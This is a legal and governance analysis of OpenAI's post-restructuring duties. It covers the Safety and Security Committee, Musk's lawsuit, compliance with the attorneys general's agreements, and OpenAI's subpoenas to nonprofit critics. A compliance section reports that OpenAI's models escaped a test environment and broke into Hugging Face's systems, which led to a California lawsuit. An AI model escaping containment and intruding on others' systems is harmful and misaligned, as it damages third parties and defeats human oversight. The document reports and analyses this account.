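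OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Sam Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). Paragraphs 9 to 11 give it much more authority. It belongs to the Foundation and is responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" that the whole group follows when developing and deploying models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

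The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings. The chair must also receive whatever information the PBC's directors regularly get, plus anything further they receive about safety and security. The chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety and model robustness. OpenAI appointed him to its board as a technical director before the agreement gave his position special importance.

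Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who served only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

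*OpenAI Report Card* concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline. The wording leaves some doubt. Paragraph 14 refers to a "current" Foundation director, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which sounds as if an existing director would leave the company's board. OpenAI instead appointed a newcomer, so all the existing overlapping directors kept both seats. Delaware's version, as its attorney general summarised it, requires only that two directors sit outside the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

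The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says that sharing directors helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who knew little about the business would struggle to oversee it. But the nine shared directors have different duties on each board and must keep switching between them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, which would make the overlap matter more.

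Paragraph 21 requires yearly training for directors who hold both positions. The stated aim is to ensure that these directors owe their duties "to the mission, not to private or other interests". Read alone, this could mean that they must always put the mission first, even when they act for the company. That reading is hard to accept because it would make the special rule in paragraph 8 unnecessary. Still, OpenAI agreed to this wording, and a critic could fairly quote it to a director who defended an aggressive lawsuit as good for shareholders.

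Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish at least one report a year demonstrating progress toward the mission. It doesn't specify the report's contents, so OpenAI can leave out its lobbying and litigation. Not For Private Gain asked for the first report to cover eight topics, but even that list doesn't include lobbying or litigation.

Paragraph 18 may be more useful to critics. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The meetings cover OpenAI's "operations and progress towards its mission", which is broad enough for officials to ask why the company had sent a subpoena or opposed a bill. But the paragraph gives them no power to make OpenAI change its conduct.

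Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to move either headquarters out of California or to let the company change hands, alter its mission or weaken the control shares. An ordinary change in lobbying strategy requires no notice.

Delaware's conditions are very similar. Jennings wanted the nonprofit's safety mission to have primacy "throughout the OpenAI enterprise", but the condition she secured uses the same limited phrase, "safety and security issues". Neither her published list of commitments nor the California agreement sets conditions on how OpenAI lobbies, sues or treats its critics. Paragraph 25 of the agreement rules out unwritten understandings, so nobody can claim that OpenAI made a promise about these subjects during the negotiations.

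### Whether opposing a safety law is a "safety and security issue"

If opposing a safety law counts as a safety and security issue, OpenAI's directors must ignore what the law would cost investors when deciding whether to oppose it. Otherwise, they can consider that cost, as they can with any other regulation.

The text gives the broad reading some support. Paragraph 8 covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", "including" the committee's decisions, which suggests that the rule reaches further than those decisions. A law may determine which tests OpenAI runs and whom it tells about an accident, so opposing such a law is, in substance, a decision about how safely OpenAI will operate. It would be strange if the board had to ignore profit when it chose its own safety tests but could consider profit when it asked a legislature not to require the same tests.

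Read narrowly, the phrase covers only what OpenAI does with its models. Paragraph 9 connects the committee's work to "model development and deployment", and the approval right covers safety and security "as described above". On this reading, a letter to a legislator isn't covered because it is neither development nor deployment. Safety bills also raise questions about costs, competition and which level of government should regulate, so the limits of a rule on lobbying would be hard to define. The attorneys general knew how to write specific conditions and could have included lobbying in this one.

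The narrow reading is probably what the parties had in mind. Even Not For Private Gain, whose argument the broad reading would help, treated the lack of an explicit rule on lobbying as a gap. The broad reading is strongest for a bill that would directly govern how OpenAI tests or releases its models, and weakest for a general bill on a subject such as liability or data centres.

Two unpublished documents might settle the matter: the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that describes the committee's authority. Bracy and Aguilar note that the company's certificate does not define safety and security decisions. By September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it understood the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain, which also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

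The committee itself may be able to widen the rule's scope. Paragraph 8 applies the rule to "all actions and decisions" that committee members take in that role. If the committee decided to review OpenAI's position on a safety bill, its members would have to consider only the mission when doing so. The unpublished contract would again determine whether the company had to follow their conclusion.

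### A subpoena to a critic

Suppose a competitor sues the OpenAI PBC, and OpenAI's lawyers suspect that the competitor is funding a small nonprofit that has criticised OpenAI. They want to subpoena the nonprofit. Its documents might help at trial, but finding and reviewing them would cost the nonprofit a large part of its annual budget.

The legal department would normally decide whether to issue the subpoena with its outside lawyers, and might consult the chief executive. The California agreement doesn't require them to ask the board, or even to tell it. If the board did consider the subpoena, the directors would have to balance the benefit to stockholders against the mission and the interests of people materially affected. The nonprofit could well count as one of those affected, so the directors should consider its costs. They could still approve the subpoena, and section 365 would protect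 almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in the case.

The general counsel, the chief executive or a majority of the PBC's board could stop the subpoena. The Safety and Security Committee almost certainly could not, because a demand for a critic's emails has little to do with developing or deploying a model. Kolter and Christiano could object as observers at a board meeting if the subpoena were on the agenda. The Foundation cannot veto the subpoena and could only threaten to replace the company's directors, which would be a drastic response to a single legal demand.

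The duty changes if the competitor has also sued the Foundation and the subpoena goes out in the Foundation's name. The Foundation's directors have no stockholders to satisfy, and paragraph 5 requires them to act for the mission, so they would need to believe that the subpoena served humanity's interest in beneficial AGI. This might not be difficult if the lawsuit threatened the Foundation's control of OpenAI, since they could argue that defending the charity was part of the mission. But they would have more trouble justifying requests that went beyond the lawsuit, such as a request for everything the subpoenaed nonprofit had written about a safety bill.

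### A letter against a safety bill

Suppose a state bill would require an independent audit before each major model release. OpenAI expects the audits to cost $50 million a year and delay each release by a month. Its policy staff draft a letter asking the governor to veto the bill.

As with the subpoena, managers can probably send the letter without asking a director. The mission-only rule binds the PBC's board and the committee's members, and doesn't expressly mention the company's other staff. Altman is a director as well as the chief executive, but approving a letter as chief executive isn't a decision of the board. So even on the broad reading, the rule might apply only if somebody took the letter to the board or the committee.

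If the letter does reach the board, directors can consider the $50 million and the sales lost during each delay under the narrow reading, but not under the broad one. Under the broad reading, they must apparently also disregard any fall in the value of the Foundation's shares, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the rule excludes stockholders' financial interests. The wording seems meant to exclude the argument that a poorer Foundation could fund less medical research, though a determined director could present this argument as a point about the mission.

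The board could still oppose the bill on the broad reading. Directors might sincerely believe that the auditors would be incompetent, that a stolen copy of an unreleased model would be more dangerous than a missed flaw, or that the delays would give the lead to a less careful developer. Each of these reasons concerns the mission, so the rule would allow it. The rule would matter most for a director who thought the bill was good for safety but too expensive, because that director could no longer vote to oppose it.

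More people could stop this letter than could stop the subpoena. On the broad reading, the committee could claim that the letter needed its approval. Kolter would have a right to see anything about safety that the company's directors received, but if managers had told the directors nothing, he might first learn of the letter from a newspaper. The Foundation's board could object, but Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for a majority of its eleven members, all from members who also sit on the company's board.

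The Foundation could also act before a dispute arose. It could ask the company's directors to add a rule to their governance guidelines requiring board approval before OpenAI opposed a safety bill or subpoenaed a nonprofit critic. If the directors refused, the Foundation could replace them. Under paragraph 7, the company could not later drop the rule without the Foundation's consent.

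## What attorneys general and courts have enforced

Very few people could sue OpenAI's directors if they neglected the mission. Two attorneys general have used their powers to change OpenAI's structure, and Elon Musk, an early donor, took his case to a jury trial. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, and no official has publicly cited the mission in objecting to how the company treats its critics.

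### Who has standing

An attorney general can sue a charity, or the people who run it, for misusing charitable assets, even without having suffered a personal loss. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where its Foundation is incorporated, and California, where the Foundation has its headquarters. An attorney general can also decline to sue, and a critic who thinks that too lenient ordinarily can't force a suit.

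California lets private people apply to bring such a case in the state's name, as "relators". Musk applied, and the state turned him down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta.

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders of a PBC can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit only if they together own at least 2% of the company. When OpenAI's recapitalization closed, 2% was worth about $10 billion. For a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. That lower threshold has applied to Anthropic since its listing in November 2026, and it would apply to OpenAI if it listed. Many more people could then sue, including investors who sympathised with the company's critics, but section 365 would still give directors' decisions broad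 protection.

Courts sometimes let donors enforce the terms of their own gifts, and Musk relied on this. Critics and other members of the public usually have no such right. They can petition an attorney general, or ask to file a brief in someone else's case, as Encode did in Musk's. Law360's list of court papers includes Encode's brief, Microsoft's opposition to it, and a separate brief from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings. Filing a brief lets outsiders argue a point but gives them no control over the case. A nonprofit subpoenaed by OpenAI can ask a judge to narrow the subpoena under the ordinary rules of litigation, but it can't sue on the grounds that the subpoena betrays OpenAI's mission.

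### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general's review of OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case in which its charitable status made a difference. When the review ended in October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office said it had been investigating for a year and a half, and the Delaware Department of Justice said its review had lasted more than a year. Both offices were therefore already at work in December 2024, when OpenAI's board published its plan to let the business run without the nonprofit's oversight.

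On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop that plan. They argued that a corporate board "with no accountability for the public interest" would make every important decision at OpenAI. They also compared OpenAI to the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, and asked Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets properly valued.

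OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, its outside lawyers answered the petition in their letter to Bonta. They mainly argued that the petitioners were attacking a conversion nobody was proposing. They also denied that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets. Those assets, they wrote, were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the for-profit business, and the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation. The lawyers added that the health-care cases had relied on statutes that didn't apply to OpenAI, and that charities may lawfully control profitable companies, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the maker of the Firefox browser.

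The Mozilla comparison is a good answer to the claim that a charity can't own a business like this. The complaint about misconceptions is less fair. The petitioners had written that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. The letter called this "just not true", but it had been a reasonable description of OpenAI's plan until ten days earlier.

The letter is also evidence of how OpenAI treats critics and regulators. Its lawyers praised the petitioners' work and said that OpenAI's new commission on charitable giving had contacted each of them for advice. But they wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". They didn't claim that a competitor was behind the petition, though a reader could easily suspect it from the letter.

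OpenAI was more accommodating toward Bonta. Its lawyers had arguments about the limits of his authority and about whether California or Delaware law should apply, but they chose not to press them, saying that OpenAI and both attorneys general were cooperating productively. This was a real concession, because a company that expected to fight would probably have made those arguments. It was also sensible, because OpenAI needed both offices' consent soon.

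### Why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control

OpenAI says that its board changed the plan after consulting civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Investors and Musk were also pressuring the company at the time, so charity law may not be the only reason for the reversal.

OpenAI needed the restructuring for its fundraising. Its lawyers told Bonta that many investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that the money it had raised was conditional on changing the structure soon. SoftBank, for instance, had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on the restructuring and on an end to the cap on returns. This gave the attorneys general a lot of leverage, since a long court fight could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if it won.

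The same deadline may explain why OpenAI gave up this part of the plan. Investors mainly wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and they could have those while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI's concession was therefore smaller than it first appears. Keeping the cap would have hurt investors far more, and the attorneys general did not require it.

Musk's lawsuit added some risk to the restructuring. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it but offered an early trial, citing the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". Musk and other investors had also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling stake. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but a charity that gives up something valuable should get a fair price for it, and Musk had named a price for control of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the bid would be irrelevant if control didn't change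 hands. By keeping the nonprofit in charge, OpenAI avoided an argument about what that control was worth.

The petitioners' contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI reversed course 26 days after they wrote to Bonta, but his investigation was already about a year old. The petitioners had no power to stop the plan themselves, but they may have given the attorneys general legal arguments or made it politically easier to insist on changes.

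Charity law probably mattered most, because the other pressures depended on it. Without it, the petitioners could not have appealed to an official with the power to stop the plan, a low price for control would have been a matter for shareholders, and investors' deadlines would have pushed OpenAI toward the structure investors preferred. OpenAI's directors already owed a duty to the mission when they announced the December 2024 plan, and they dropped the plan after two officials with the power to challenge it had become involved. The reversal therefore fits the view that independent enforcement is decisive, and is not evidence that the directors constrained the company on their own.

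### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, after founding a competitor, xAI. His most important claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, which oblige the recipient to use it only for that purpose. Musk said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would make its technology open source and remain a nonprofit.

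Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction on 4 March 2025 because he had not shown he was likely to win. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that she had asked at a hearing why he gave so much without a written contract, and remarked that it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake". She also thought his bid for OpenAI undermined his claim that the restructuring would harm him irreparably. OpenAI welcomed the ruling and said the case had "always been about competition".

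OpenAI then tried to end the case before trial. In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing to bring the trust claim because he had donated through an intermediary, and that no charitable trust existed. On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that neither argument prevented a trial. She wrote that denying standing to people who donate through intermediaries would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

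The judge also cited a private note from 2017 by Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". The note is awkward for OpenAI, but Brockman may have been trying not to make a promise he might break. The judge described the evidence about Musk's terms as unclear and ruled only that a jury should weigh it. OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit baseless and "part of his ongoing pattern of harassment".

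The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion. The money would have gone to the OpenAI Foundation rather than to Musk, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the for-profit business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions and had supported creating a for-profit business, provided he could control it.

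On 18 May, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The trust claim had a three-year limit and he had filed the case in August 2024, so the question was whether he had known enough to sue before August 2021. OpenAI stressed that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

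Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission or whether a charitable trust existed. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They had answered only questions about timing, so William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, overstated the decision when he called it "substantive" rather than technical and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk also overstated what the case had established when he wrote that nobody who followed it in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

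Time limits are a general problem for donors who want to enforce a mission, because an organisation may move away from it in small, public steps over many years. After the first step, a donor may have too little evidence of a breach, and by the time the change is obvious it may be too late to sue. Attorneys general have longer. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring a charitable-trust case, so a claim about OpenAI's 2019 restructuring could in principle still be in time.

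Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because he thought the result would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The verdict sets no such precedent, since it concerns only when he sued. An appeal looks difficult to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). News outlets had reported no decision on the appeal by early December 2026. Even if Musk won on the timing question, the result would probably be another trial rather than a ruling on the mission.

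University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of nonprofit governance. Musk was an especially awkward enforcer because, as a competitor, he stood to gain if OpenAI lost. But few people without his wealth could have paid for such a case, and it made OpenAI disclose a good deal. For instance, Zico Kolter testified at the trial about how the Safety and Security Committee delayed two models.

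### Compliance with the California agreement

OpenAI's agreement with California has been the main enforceable statement of its duties to the public since October 2025. The only parties to that agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are OpenAI and the attorney general, who signed for the people of California. Critics can point out breaches, but because they aren't parties, they probably can't sue over them.

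In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the agreement and its Delaware counterpart.

| Judgement | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's control shares; the shared mission; publishing the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
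| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; written approvals; the committee's role and approval right; its chair's access to company meetings; meetings with officials; advance notice of major changes; directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety and security; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors at the company |
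| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the company's annual public report |

These critics had every reason to look for a breach and did not claim to have proved one. But they could confirm compliance with only five of the 20 commitments. They presumed compliance with eight more because they had seen no sign of a breach, though the public would not see a breach of some of these, such as a missed training session. Bonta's office can find out much more. It meets OpenAI's leaders regularly, and the agreement lets it hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which should help given its limited budget.

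The most serious doubt concerns the mission-only rule for safety and security. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and calls into question whether OpenAI puts safety first. The question is fair, but the rule governs what directors may consider, so a board could follow it and still make a terrible decision. Many of the decisions before the incident may never have reached a director. Proving a breach would require minutes, emails or testimony showing that directors had weighed safety against money.

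OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. In August it also promised new safeguards and an updated policy on dangerous capabilities, and said it was slowing model training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for these changes but notes that they came only after the accident.

OpenAI meets the requirement for independent directors if "independent" only means not employed by the company, since Altman is the only director who works there. The coalition objects that most of the directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. The agreement lets the board decide whether such a tie compromises a director's independence, so OpenAI would find this commitment hard to violate.

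### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card*, which the EyesOnOpenAI coalition published in October 2026, is much harsher. The coalition, made up of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, campaigned against the restructuring. It writes that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, "even though the agreement and the law require it". This overstates the requirement, which applies to the company only on safety and security issues.

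The coalition concluded that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That complaint is reasonable, given how much the two boards still overlap after Paul Christiano's appointment. But the attorneys general negotiated over this overlap and settled for a second outside director, so if the overlap is too large, the problem is at least partly in the agreement.

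The coalition also describes a pattern of self-dealing. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI power. The agreement doesn't forbid such deals. It requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies, whose details are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors with shares recused themselves. A director who profits from OpenAI's growth has a personal reason to resist anyone who would slow it.

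The coalition's charges on safety are the weakest legally. Its claim that OpenAI removed safety from the mission concerns only the wording of a tax form. The coalition also says OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, which may well have made its models less safe, but the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team. The coalition has a better argument about the Safety and Security Committee. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and Not For Private Gain had found no sign of staff supporting the committee's part-time members. OpenAI could easily answer this by publishing what support it provides.

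OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward the mission would be an obvious place to do so. The company had not published it by September 2026, but it was not yet late, since the coalition expected it about a year after the recapitalization closed at the end of October 2025.

### Appeals to other regulators

In May 2026, during Musk's trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, said that the trial was producing new evidence of OpenAI's "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status", according to the Economic Security Project. In July, Bracy and Aguilar, two members of the coalition, reported that Bonta's office had later confirmed, in reply to a public records request, that it had an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. They don't mention what the office was investigating, so the confirmation is less informative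 than it sounds.

The coalition also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that reviews stock market listings, asking it to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company fully discloses the risks of its governance. Ten state attorneys general separately asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

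The SEC's job is to protect investors, so the coalition has to present the mission as a financial risk to them. It argues that shareholders should know the company will be controlled by a charity with a legal duty to put its mission above the share price. The SEC can't make OpenAI follow the mission, but its disclosure rules could help those who want to enforce it. Companies that list in the United States must file their most important contracts, which might include the unpublished contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right.

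In November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the OpenAI PBC over the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public about safety and stonewalling his investigation. Its first page cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not charity law. Bonta's lawyers argue that AI developers must act safely and transparently "like any business", so California could have brought much the same case against a developer with no public mission.

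## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or another competitor was behind the groups. Of the seven, only Encode had clearly taken part in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's requests to Encode fit that explanation, but two went far beyond it, including one for everything Encode had on a safety bill then before California's legislature.

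### The seven recipients

OpenAI was interested in Musk's allies because of its own claims against him. In its April 2025 countersuit, OpenAI (2025) called Musk's offer for the charity's controlling stake a "fake takeover bid" and the latest in a series of attacks. It said these attacks threatened its ability to "govern in service of its mission". Evidence that Musk had recruited other organisations to attack OpenAI would have helped its case.

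Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received separate subpoenas in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Tyler Johnston received his at home in Oklahoma on 19 August. He runs the Midas Project, which he explained applies the methods of animal-rights watchdogs to AI companies, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. By 20 October, at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas, The Verge reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

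| Recipient | Its criticism of OpenAI | Part in Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Campaigned against the restructuring and for SB 53 | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project | Published the OpenAI Files, an investigation of the company's governance | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Joined the Not For Private Gain letter | None |
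| Ekō | Ran a petition to protect the nonprofit mission | None |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Opposed the restructuring | None known |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on the risks of advanced AI | None known |
| San Francisco Foundation | Helped lead the coalition that petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta | None known |

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing in Musk's case but, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked on the same campaign, so he was not neutral, but OpenAI has not disputed this part of his account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said only that groups such as the Midas Project had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. thezvi reprints both men's posts.

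### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon argued that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in his support. Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon found it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He described the subpoena as routine and not an accusation against anyone, and said Encode could tell OpenAI if it had no relevant documents.

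He also answered the complaint about the sheriff's deputy at Calvin's door. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often serve legal papers part-time, and that the vendor had told OpenAI's lawyers someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary says that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them. OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in its competitors.

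OpenAI had some reason to suspect that a competitor was funding its critics. Musk had tried to enlist Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in his bid for OpenAI, though Zuckerberg did not join (Malay Mail, 2025). Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly, so a competitor could fund OpenAI's critics secretly.

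OpenAI's evidence about the groups themselves was much weaker. It suspected a link between Musk and CANI because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested the groups were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

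Groups that worry about AI safety had their own reason to want a charity in control of OpenAI, so agreeing with Musk about the restructuring doesn't show that they were working for him. Page says all four groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk, and both Encode and Johnston deny taking his money.

### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the requests so that people could judge their purpose for themselves.

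| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Fit with the search for a hidden competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Close |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit | Fairly close, though the institute is another nonprofit |
| 3 | Encode's communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Fairly close |
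| 4 | Documents on donations, loans or investments from Musk | Close |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Partial |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to them | Poor |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any on Musk's involvement | Poor |
| 8 | Documents on any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Close |
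| 9 | Documents on Musk's bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Fairly close |

Request 5 is the hardest to judge. A question about Musk alone would miss money that a competitor gave through an intermediary, but a full list of donors would also expose those with no connection to AI. OpenAI could have asked only about large gifts, or about donors with a stake in an AI company. Page adds that Encode's brief already contained funding information. That information probably shows who paid for Encode's part in the case, but not who funds Encode in general, which is what Kwon and O'Leary wanted to know.

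Requests 6 and 7 are much harder to defend. OpenAI did not need Encode's help to learn about its own governance, and request 7 covered Encode's private discussions of SB 53, a bill that would regulate OpenAI, whether or not anyone had mentioned Musk. Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard language because lawyers open broadly and then negotiate, which fairly describes a lot of American litigation. But when OpenAI's lawyers asked about a campaign in request 8, they limited the question to Musk's part in it, and they could have limited the SB 53 request in the same way.

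Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, as Kwon stressed. It did demand all of the Midas Project's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance, which must have covered most of the group's work on the company. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which of its former employees his group had talked to and what it had told them. Former employees who had talked to the group in confidence had good reason not to want this disclosed.

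According to Page, OpenAI asked LASST about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Musk had publicly supported it, so a question about his role would have made some sense. The other was AB 501, whose original version would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit.

### How a critic can resist a subpoena

In a federal case, a party's lawyer can subpoena someone outside the case without asking a judge. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the lawyer to take reasonable steps to avoid unduly burdening the recipient. Any documents requested must also be relevant to a claim or defence in the case and proportionate to its needs.

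The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, usually within 14 days. It then doesn't have to hand anything over unless a judge orders it to at the other side's request. Judges must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and they can make the party that issued it pay the recipient's legal fees.

Refusing is therefore simple in principle, but it still takes a lawyer. One who charges $700 an hour and spends 40 hours studying the demand, finding out what documents exist and writing the objections would bill $28,000 before any hearing, and the nonprofit might never recover it. Page called the subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism" for this reason, whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone or was only fishing for evidence.

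Advocacy groups have a further defence under the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the names of the NAACP's ordinary members, who had faced threats and lost jobs when people learned of their membership. The same protection applies when a private company wants the information, because a court would have to order the disclosure.

*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a decision by the federal appeals court that covers California, is closer to Encode's situation. Opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage had asked for the internal messages of the campaign behind it. The court held that a group must first show that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that its request is narrow, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. The campaign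 did not have to produce its private messages about strategy.

Encode's internal messages about how to campaign for SB 53 look very similar to the internal campaign communications that *Perry* covers. OpenAI would have had trouble showing that they were highly relevant to whether Musk had harassed the company. Encode's emails to legislators had less protection because they weren't internal, but OpenAI would still have had to show why they mattered to the lawsuit.

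Calvin went too far when he wrote that OpenAI had "no legal right to ask for this information", at least if he meant all of it. Request 4, about money from Musk, was narrow and concerned OpenAI's actual claim. A judge might well have enforced it, unless Encode could show that Musk's own records would provide the same information.

It's less clear how unusual the subpoenas were. Page said nonprofits often file briefs on public policy and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He joked that a subpoena must be on its way to Delaware's attorney general, who had filed a brief in the same case. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, however, thought Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic.

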